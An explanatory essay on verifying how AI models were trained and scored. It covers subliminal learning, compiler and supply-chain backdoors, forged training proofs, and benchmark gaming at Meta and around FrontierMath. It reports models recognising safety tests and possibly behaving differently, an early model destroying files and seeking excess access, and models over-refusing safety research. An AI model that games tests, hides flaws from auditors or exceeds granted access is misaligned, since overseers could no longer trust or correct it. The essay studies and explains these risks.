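The Stanford search worked because the illegal images were recognisable. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output, so the training data contains nothing recognisable to search for. This can happen without anyone intending harm, unlike data poisoning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. The researchers instructed one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone. The second model sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and gave replies such as "Purrfect!". Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model.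 Other researchers later reproduced it in one of Google's Gemma models.

An auditor who read every line of this training data would see only numbers. The explanation is the data's *lineage*, meaning which model produced the numbers and under what conditions.

How widely subliminal learning occurs is in dispute. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. If that is right, the effect may matter less when developers train all of a model's weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the researchers concentrated on open models. An auditor at a developer could look up which method the developer used.

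The experiment also shows that a record of lineage has to include the prompt given to a model as well as the model's name. The love of cats came from an instruction to an otherwise ordinary model, so an auditor would have seen nothing unusual in a log of the kind that Banerjee and Aarne recommended if it listed only the name.

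## Checking how software was built, and whether that works for trained models

A record of a model's training is useful only if it describes the model that the developer released. Software engineers have faced a similar problem since the 1970s. Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and a program called a *compiler* translates it into an *executable*, the instructions that a computer runs. Reviewers mostly read the source code, which may not match the executable that customers run.

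### A backdoor that is missing from the source code

The best-known demonstration comes from Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he explained how a compiler can pass on something that its source code does not contain.

Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it translates, and use one version to compile the next. Thompson's harmless example is the symbol \v, which stands for the vertical tab character. To add it to a compiler, a programmer first defines \v in the source as character number 11, then compiles and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with \v, because the installed compiler translates \v to 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler puts it into the next one it compiles.

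An attacker can use the same trick in three steps:

1. Change the compiler's source so that it recognises the Unix login program and adds a second password that always works.
2. Change it further so that it recognises its own source and inserts both changes whenever it compiles itself.
3. Compile and install this version, then delete both changes from the source.

From then on, clean source code produces a corrupted compiler, which produces a corrupted login program. An auditor could read every line of both programs' source code without finding the backdoor. It is in the executable, so someone could find it by studying the machine instructions. However, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) considers repeated reviews of that kind impractical for industrial compilers.

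Recompiling the source with the suspect compiler does not help, because a corrupted compiler reproduces itself exactly. Wheeler's method brings in a second, unrelated compiler, *T*. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler *A* is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source, *s*. The tester compiles that source twice:

stage 1 = *s* compiled by *T*

stage 2 = *s* compiled by stage 1

Stage 1 will differ from *A* because *T* translates source code differently. But if *A* has not been tampered with, both programs do what *s* specifies, just as two compilers may turn an instruction to print 2 + 2 into different machine code and both resulting programs still print 4. Stage 1 and *A* are themselves compilers, so they should produce the same output when given *s*, and stage 2 should match *A* bit for bit. If *A* contains Thompson's attack, stage 2 will lack it and the files will differ.

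The method assumes that *T* contains no hidden code that affects this test, that it interprets the language in the same way, and that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. *T* can be slow, or even secret, because it is needed only for this test. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that contained a deliberate attack.

A match shows only that the source and the executable correspond, so someone still has to read the source for malicious code. The test also requires good records. Wheeler found that many organisations could not regenerate their own executables because they had not recorded everything that went into them.

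### Rebuilding software and signing build records

For most programs, which are not compilers, a simpler comparison is often enough. The Reproducible Builds project calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate identical files. To check this, a tester rebuilds the program and compares its hash (a short value computed from the file's contents) with that of the official version.

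When outsiders cannot rebuild a program, they may have to rely on an *attestation*, a signed statement about how it was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard, sets three levels for these records. At level 1, the record exists but is trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 also protects against tampering during the build, for example by preventing code that customers run on the service from accessing the signing key.

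The attack on SolarWinds, disclosed in December 2020, shows why the build needs this protection. Many organisations, including much of the US federal government, used the company's Orion software to manage their networks. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a tool that attackers had installed on a SolarWinds build server. Every second, the tool checked for a running compiler. If the compiler was building Orion, the tool replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. Before the swap, it checked that the file was the version it expected, since a failed build might have led developers to investigate.

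SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as a normal update, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported. The signature correctly showed that the file came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since signing, but it could not reveal changes made to the code before then.

A second build on a clean machine would have produced a different file, provided Orion's builds were reproducible. Cybersecurity Dive reported growing interest in comparing builds this way after the attack, though Wheeler expected makers of closed-source software to adopt the practice more slowly. According to its *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development*, SolarWinds now runs parallel builds in temporary environments and has changed its compilation so that the same source always produces the same file.

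Malka (2025) recounts in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* how a maintainer with the pseudonym Jia Tan spent three years preparing a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program used throughout Linux. The signed source package that Linux distributors downloaded contained everything needed to build the backdoor, some of which was missing from the public code repository. Commenters in an online discussion, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, pointed out that anyone who rebuilt the program from that package would have reproduced the backdoor exactly.

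Malka proposes building the program twice, once from the package and once from an independently obtained copy of the source, and comparing the results. This would reveal hidden code only if the build activates it. Andres Freund, the engineer who discovered the backdoor in March 2024, reported that it entered the program only during builds of Debian or RPM packages, two common Linux formats. The same comparison in another build system could have produced matching programs.

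| Check | Thompson's compiler | SolarWinds | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the release | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Rebuild from the supplied source with the usual compiler | Misses it | Catches it on a clean machine | Misses it |
| Rebuild from an independent copy of the source | Misses it | Catches it on a clean machine | Catches it if the hidden code activates |
| Diverse double-compiling | Catches it | Does not apply | Does not apply |
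| Signed build record | Misses it | Misses it if the attacker controls the build service | Could show that the package did not come from the repository alone |

SLSA does not claim to deal with producers who intentionally make malicious closed-source software. For open-source software, it can at least force an attacker to put the malicious code in the public repository, where others may notice it.

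Testing the finished programs could also have exposed the last two attacks, though with more effort. Freund found the XZ backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. The code inserted into Orion was readable once an analyst had converted the executable back into something like source code, but SolarWinds' customers had used the compromised software for months before anyone found the problem.

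### Why a trained model has no correct hash

A model file also has a hash, which customers can use to check that they downloaded the file the developer released. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* points out that customers can't learn anything from this hash about how the developer trained the model.

A mismatch after rebuilding a reproducible program is a sign of trouble, but an honest developer should expect one after repeating a large training run, because rounding differences compound over millions of training steps. Suppose an attacker breaks into a training cluster and produces a backdoored model. An auditor who repeats the training on a clean cluster will get a model with a different hash, but this isn't evidence of the attack, because the hashes would have differed anyway.

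Signed build records do not solve this problem, because the cluster's own signing system would sign the backdoored model, just as SolarWinds signed the corrupted update. *The Grand Software Supply Chain* argues that SLSA and similar systems move trust from the file to whoever attests to the build process. An attacker who controls the attestation system, or the training environment it reports on, can obtain a valid record for a corrupted run.

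Developers can remove some of the variation by fixing random seeds and the order of calculations, though this usually slows training. The auditor would still need comparable hardware and enough money to repeat a frontier training run. An exact match would have the same limit as Wheeler's test, showing only that the weights correspond to the recorded data and code. If that data included number sequences that carry a hidden preference through subliminal learning, retraining would reproduce the preference.

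Models trained on older models' transcripts also resemble Thompson's compilers, since they can inherit a habit that nobody wrote down. As a counterpart to using a second compiler, a developer could train a new model on transcripts from an unrelated family of models. But the new model would differ from the original for many reasons unrelated to the inherited habit, so comparing the two would not isolate it.

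*The Grand Software Supply Chain* recommends dividing the work. Steps such as preparing data and converting model files can give identical results each time, so auditors can check them by comparing hashes. Only training would then need another kind of evidence.

### Re-running part of the training

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning*, in which the developer keeps a training log with checkpoints and a verifier reruns short stretches of the training. These stretches are reproducible apart from small rounding differences, even though whole runs are not.

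Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, use a relative measure of the difference:

error = distance between the re-run's end and the logged end ÷ distance the re-run moved

If the re-run moves the weights by 10 units and ends 0.01 units from the logged checkpoint, the error is 0.001. If the developer skipped the training and logged the starting weights as the ending weights, the error is 1. The verifier sets a tolerance between the two, high enough to accept ordinary rounding differences.

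The logs take up a lot of space. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fill two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand checkpoints would fill two petabytes, not counting the other information needed to resume training.

Jia and colleagues wanted to let developers prove that they had trained a model, for instance in a dispute over a stolen one. They argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as honest training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) disproved this by showing how a forger could start from a finished model, invent earlier checkpoints and adjust the training examples so that the re-run steps stayed within the tolerance.

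*Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) found forgeries that took less computation and worked under a wider range of verification settings. One weakness was that the original method checked only the largest changes in the weights, so a forger could carry out a few large training steps honestly for the verifier to check and make up the rest. The researchers concluded that nobody could design a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

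*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, describes a *proof of training data*, in which a developer tries to convince a verifier that particular data produced a model. The developer commits to a random seed in advance, which limits its freedom to choose convenient starting weights or data order. It later gives the verifier the data, code and checkpoints.

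The verifier can re-run some stretches of training, or can run the checkpoints on a sample of examples, which takes far less computation than repeating the training. A model is temporarily better than usual at predicting examples it has just trained on. At each checkpoint, its predictions should therefore have improved more on the examples logged as recent than on examples the developer had not yet used. If they have not, the developer may have trained on something else.

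Choi and colleagues reported that their checks caught every attack then known against proof-of-learning. But the test of recent examples can only check data that appears in the log. If a developer adds a few hundred poisoned documents without logging them, the verifier does not know which documents to test. Re-running the affected stretch of training could expose the addition, but only if the verifier chooses that stretch.

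### How much a spot-check can find

SciCheck, published in November 2026, calculates the chance of choosing the right stretch. The developer first posts a "blueprint" that fixes the data, model design and training procedure for one run. During training, it publishes digests that commit it to its checkpoints. The verifier then picks segments at random and re-runs them. If the developer fabricated a share *s* of the segments and the verifier checks *k* of them, then

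chance of passing ≤ (1 − *s*)ᵏ

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, and checked ten segments per run.

| Share of the run fabricated | Calculated limit on the chance of passing | Fabricated runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The highest figure in the first row is above the limit mainly because of unlucky draws. In one case, though, the verifier checked a partly fabricated segment and still accepted it. The developer had computed only 35 of the segment's 50 steps, and the verifier did not detect that the other 15 were missing because its tolerance was too loose.

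Checking 29 segments would catch at least 95% of runs in which a tenth of the segments were fabricated. A single altered segment is much harder to find. In these experiments, ten checks had between a 1.5% and 12% chance of finding it. If a training run had 100,000 segments and only one was altered, 29 random checks would have a 0.03% chance.

The verifier also trains a reference model and compares statistics from the two runs, such as how consistently the gradients point in one direction. If an attacker reverses a random share *s* of the gradient's entries, this measure falls to about (1 − 2*s*)² of its normal value, so reversing 10% reduces it to 64%. But runs whose fabricated parts copied statistics from real training looked almost the same as honest ones, and only re-running segments caught them.

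Checking one submitted run took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as repeating the training, mostly because of the reference model. Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgeries designed to defeat re-running. Their protocol does not yet require the logged segments to form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model, so a developer could log one run and submit the model from another. Even with that fixed, a poisoned document in the blueprint's own data would pass, because the verifier would train on it too.

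### Proofs without re-running

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the private information that makes it true. To prove how it trained a model, a developer first publishes commitments to its data and weights, which keep the data and weights secret but prevent the developer from changing them later. It then translates the arithmetic of each training step into equations and produces a proof that the committed values satisfy them. The verifier does not need to see the data or repeat the training, and chance differences between runs do not matter, because the proof concerns one particular run. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that checking such a proof typically takes much less computation than the work it verifies.

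Producing the proof is expensive. Kaizen, a system presented in 2024, handled an image classifier with 10 million parameters. It needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, although a verifier could check the proof in about 130 milliseconds. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take

10,000 × 15 minutes = 150,000 minutes ≈ 104 days

An earlier system, zkDL, reportedly took less than a second per step for a simpler network of the same size, so proving time depends heavily on the network and on what the proof covers. A trillion-parameter model is 100,000 times larger than either network.

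If the cryptographic assumptions hold, a valid proof shows that the stated procedure produced the committed weights from the committed data. It does not show that the data were harmless or that the grader rewarded the right behaviour. The proof must also cover the source of the random numbers used in training, or a developer could still tamper with them.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors contain a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area designed to stop the computer's operator from reading or changing its contents. The chip can compute a hash of the program loaded there and sign that hash with a key that never leaves the hardware. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

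In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used such hardware to evaluate models. A developer loads its encrypted model into the protected area, and an auditor loads encrypted test code and questions. Neither sees the other's material. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, code and questions. A user can later check that a reply comes from the model that received that score.

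Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's hardware. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on ordinary processors without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, and they expect a version on protected graphics chips to cost as little as five times the unprotected price. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model.

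This method can attest to a test result without showing anything about training. Attesting to a large training run would require the same protection across thousands of connected chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that protected graphics chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. A year later, *The Grand Software Supply Chain* still found no hardware attestation at the scale of frontier training.

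Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The processors could combine their records into a signed claim, for example that a training run stayed below a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. The enclosure would erase its secret keys if someone opened it. Petrie and colleagues think such hardware could plausibly verify that a developer had not trained a model to underperform on tests, but that doing so without exposing the developer's secrets would be very difficult.

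The enclosure matters because the developer being audited may own the chips and keep them in its own building. In October 2025, researchers used inexpensive equipment connected to a server's memory to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD trusted hardware, in an attack called TEE.fail. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, which a dishonest operator could use to certify a computation that never ran inside the protected area.

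## How test scores were obtained: Llama 4 and FrontierMath

Trusted hardware can certify that a particular model earned a particular score. The score may still mislead people if the developer tested many versions and published only the best result, or if the model had trained on the questions.

### The Llama 4 version that Meta tested but did not release

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena and now as Arena, is a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. If one model's score is *d* points higher than another's, it should win this share of their battles:

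1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time.

On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced a new family of open models and reported an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. Meta released a different model for download. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025), and published more than 2,000 of that version's head-to-head battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

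Meta replied that it experiments with "all types of custom variants". A news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database noted that the submission did not explicitly break the site's rules.

Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* describes a more serious accusation against Meta. An anonymous post, supposedly by a former employee, alleged that managers had suggested mixing test questions into the fine-tuning data. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, called such claims "simply not true". Outsiders cannot reliably settle this from the weights because membership tests are too weak, but an auditor could search the fine-tuning data for the questions.

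In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. LeCun's statement is weaker evidence than his title suggests, because he had recently said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He did not say that Meta had trained on test questions. An auditor would need to interview the people who ran the tests and read their logs.

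### Choosing the best of 27 variants

Meta had tested many other models on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sampled battles from January to March 2025 and worked out which developers had submitted the anonymous models. It counted 27 from Meta and 10 from Google, plus another 16 from Meta on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Developers could see the scores of these private variants and did not have to publish them. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard.

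Private testing can raise a published score even if none of the variants is better than the others. Each measured score is the model's true score plus a random error, because it is based on a limited number of votes. A developer who publishes the highest of several scores tends to pick one with a large positive error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest of 27 scores will be about 2σ too high on average.

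The size of σ depends on the number of votes. A model that wins about half of 1,000 battles has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points in its win rate, or about 11 points on the site's scale.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected error in the best score | In points, with 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0σ | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 |

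An advantage of 22 points can move a model up several places. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena objected in *Our response* that the two scores' margins of error overlap. They do, and that makes choosing between the scores a problem, because a developer could publish the higher one when the difference is only chance.

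The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These two figures are hard to reconcile. Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method used for the table gives about 14 points for the same case, much closer to Arena's figure.

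Developers can gain more if their variants differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059. Arena considers this a benefit of private testing because it helps developers find their best model. That defence is fair if the developer then releases the winning model, but Meta did not do so with its experimental version of Maverick.

Further voting reduces the error. If the site adds new votes to the old ones, the expected error shrinks roughly in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. After 2,000 new votes, the 22 points become

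22 × 1,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 7

Anyone with enough voters can detect an inflated score by testing the released model again. No test of the released model can show how many variants the developer tried, because the files would be identical whether the developer tested only that model or tested 27 and chose it. If the score falls on retesting, the drop does not show whether the developer selected the best of many results, had one lucky test, or originally submitted a different model.

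Singh and colleagues could count the variants only because the variants had appeared in public battles. They did not have the variants' final scores, so their count shows that Meta had the opportunity to select among them but not how it chose. Meta and the site both have records that could show this.

The site has since tightened its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a model's pre-release score published at launch must confirm in writing that the model tested is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the site removes the model until it can retest it. Pre-release scores count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers may still test several private variants and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every result permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three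 variants at a time. Arena says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can use it.

### The same model with different software

A score also depends on the test conditions. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of small games called ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. News reports, including TNW's own, had compared the 99.9% with an older model's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The comparable score for Astra is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

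Readers could discover this because ARC Prize published both results. OpenAI's own tests were harder to interpret. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, had changed from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the test run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, found such late changes unsurprising but wanted companies to report what had changed.

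Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether chance explains the difference. A gap between 4.2% and 2% would be borderline with 500 questions and far too large to be chance with 5,000. OpenAI's test logs would contain the number of questions and the settings of each run.

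### Who had seen the FrontierMath problems

A test score can also be too high because the developer had the questions in advance. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch AI's contract barred it from revealing OpenAI's role without permission, which OpenAI gave shortly before it announced its o3 model that December.

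The public learned the terms of access in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned 300 commissioned problems and had the solutions, except for a set of 50 that was still in preparation and for which it would receive only the questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* adds that OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3.

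Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that there was "a verbal agreement" not to use the FrontierMath material in training. An auditor could check whether OpenAI kept the agreement by searching its training data for the problems, although a simple search might miss reworded copies.

Epoch AI can check part of it without OpenAI's records. A *held-out evaluation* is a test that developers keep out of training so that its score reflects ability beyond the test. If a model has learned the solutions that OpenAI received, it should do better on those problems than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

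| Problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and the one in Tier 4 was the opposite of what cheating would produce. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them were in the held-out set. If access made no difference and both sets were equally hard, one would expect about three of the eight to be in that set.

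These results are reassuring about large effects, but the held-out set is too small to rule out moderate ones. In Tiers 1–3, chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of about

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 percentage points. A gap would have to reach about 15 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. A model that had gained 10 points from memorised solutions would usually pass.

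The check is also weaker for Tiers 1–3 than for Tier 4. OpenAI has the questions for all the Tier 1–3 problems, so it could in theory have worked out the missing solutions itself. It has neither the questions nor the solutions for the held-out Tier 4 problems.

A developer can also benefit from a benchmark without training on it. If OpenAI had compared 20 equally good versions of a model on the 237 problems and released the one with the highest score, that score could be up to about 6 percentage points too high, for the same reason that the best of many Arena scores is too high. No evidence shows that OpenAI did this, but it would not have broken the agreement Besiroglu described. The held-out problems would be unlikely to expose it, but a log of every internal run of the benchmark would.

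The number of attempts matters here too. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4 in each of two runs, but 17% counting problems solved in either run. Epoch AI's results also differed from those OpenAI had reported for its own models. Epoch AI had not been involved in OpenAI's tests, so its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* could only list possible reasons: a more powerful harness, more computing time or a different selection of problems.

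Even when a test is run properly, its records can change how the score should be interpreted. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, but a preliminary analysis suggested that it had found a 2011 paper and used it to skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the paper. The answer was correct, but it was weaker evidence of original mathematical ability than a reader would infer from the score alone.

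In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so scores from before and after are not directly comparable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the hardest tier now has 43 problems. Two are public, and each of the 41 private ones is worth 2.4 percentage points. OpenAI's announcement first gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8%, which was changed to 78% and then to 83%. These scores match 36, 32 and 34 of the 41 private problems solved, and Astra's 97.6% matches 40.

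### How Anthropic kept safety tests out of training

A developer that wants a high mathematics score has an obvious reason to train its model on the test. A developer can spoil the result of a safety test even while honestly trying to make the model safer.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of 200 test scenarios. The developer tries 20 changes to the training, none of which has any real effect, and keeps the version that does best on the same scenarios. The standard error of each result is about 2.1 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of 20 is expected to be 1.87 standard errors below the true rate:

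10% − 1.87 × 2.1% ≈ 6%

The developer would report an improvement from 10% to 6%, while a new set of scenarios would still show 10%. Changes that do have an effect can also mislead if they teach the model to behave well only in situations that resemble the test. Anthropic calls this overfitting "Goodharting", and its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company tried to avoid it.

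Anthropic used *canary strings* to exclude public test sets from training. These are unique strings of characters that a test's creators put in its files so that developers can recognise and remove those files. Anthropic also stated that it had not built close copies of its alignment tests for training, and that it did not train the model directly against its alignment audits or the systems that monitor training and deployment. It acknowledged exceptions to its wider policy on written reasoning, including accidentally exposing that reasoning to graders.

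The company does act on what these tests and monitors find, so they influence training indirectly. To limit this, it separates three kinds of material:

- The audits and monitors that first reveal a problem, which nobody uses to choose between possible fixes.
- A simple test that recreates the problem, which staff can run repeatedly while they work on a fix.
- The training data for the fix, which is different from both.

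Claude models had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance in its training data, which had taught the models to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests. It chose not to address some other behaviour, such as whistleblowing, because it had not investigated the cause thoroughly enough.

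The most worrying behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview appeared when Anthropic's staff used the model for their own work. The model sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised actions such as destroying files or gaining more access than the task required. It designed these training tasks to differ from its tests and did not use the tests to refine them. It also did not try to copy the situations in which staff had seen the behaviour, so it argues that any improvement in those situations reflects a broader change in the model.

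Anthropic concluded that the risk of overfitting was low. The procedure is sensible, but outsiders have only the company's description of it. The weights do not show how often staff ran a test before settling on a fix. An auditor would need dated test logs, a record of the changes that followed each result, and the training data, to search it for copies of the test scenarios.

### Models that recognise a test

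A safety test may also mislead if the model can detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. The model might behave well because the situation looks artificial and then act differently in real use.

Kahn reports that Apollo Research, an outside assessor, found that Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. Muse Spark often identified test scenarios as "alignment traps". Meta found early evidence that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in a small subset of alignment tests, but decided that this was no reason to delay the release. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo had cited strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

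Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives an incomplete picture, because it may not mention its suspicion. Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of it in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a guide to the company's findings, gives a figure of about 29% of transcripts in the main set of behavioural tests for Mythos Preview. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method for translating internal activity into ordinary language. Live in the Future reports the following rates of unspoken awareness in Claude:

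| Situation | Share with signs of unspoken awareness |
|---|---|
| Problems from a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Safety tests involving destructive code | 16% |
| Real conversations with users who had agreed to the research | Less than 1% |

The contrast with real conversations suggests that the tests still look different from normal use. But awareness of being tested does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. Anthropic tested this by suppressing the internal activity associated with that awareness in Mythos Preview. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic had no direct evidence that this method would reveal a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test, and it did not use the method in its most realistic audits. Those audits gave the model real tools on isolated computers,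 sometimes with copies of the company's own code.

Anthropic relied most on monitoring the model during real work inside the company, where there was no test for it to recognise. Such work is less varied than a set of tests and rarely puts the model in extreme situations, so behaviour that appears only in those situations may not show up. Only the company has the evidence from this monitoring.

Overfitting and evaluation awareness both make a flawed model more likely to pass a test. Suppose a model passes a test for a certain flaw. Before the test, an auditor thought there was a 20% chance that the model had the flaw. A model without the flaw always passes. A flawed model passes 10% of the time if its training included nothing like the test, and 90% of the time if the developer trained it on close copies of the test.

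| What training included | Calculation | Chance that the model is still flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing like the test | (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) | 2% |
| Close copies of the test | (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) | 18% |

The result should reassure the auditor a great deal in the first case but barely change the auditor's mind in the second. The auditor cannot tell which case applies from the pass alone, but might be able to from the training data and test logs.

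## Aircraft software certification and the limits of testing

Passing a test is also weak evidence of safety when failures must be extremely rare. Aircraft regulators examine how manufacturers develop flight software, largely because no feasible amount of testing could show that the software is safe enough.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure catastrophic if it would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. Each such failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains one way to arrive at this figure. Suppose that 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems and each system can fail catastrophically in 10 ways, there are 100 possible catastrophic failures.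 To make even one of them unlikely over the life of the fleet, each must have a rate of at most about

1 ÷ (10,000,000 × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a program fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, any *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

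(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the program fails in fewer than 3 trials per 1,000.

The same rule works for hours of operation. Showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. On one machine, that is

3,000,000,000 ÷ 8,766 hours per year ≈ 340,000 years

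A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

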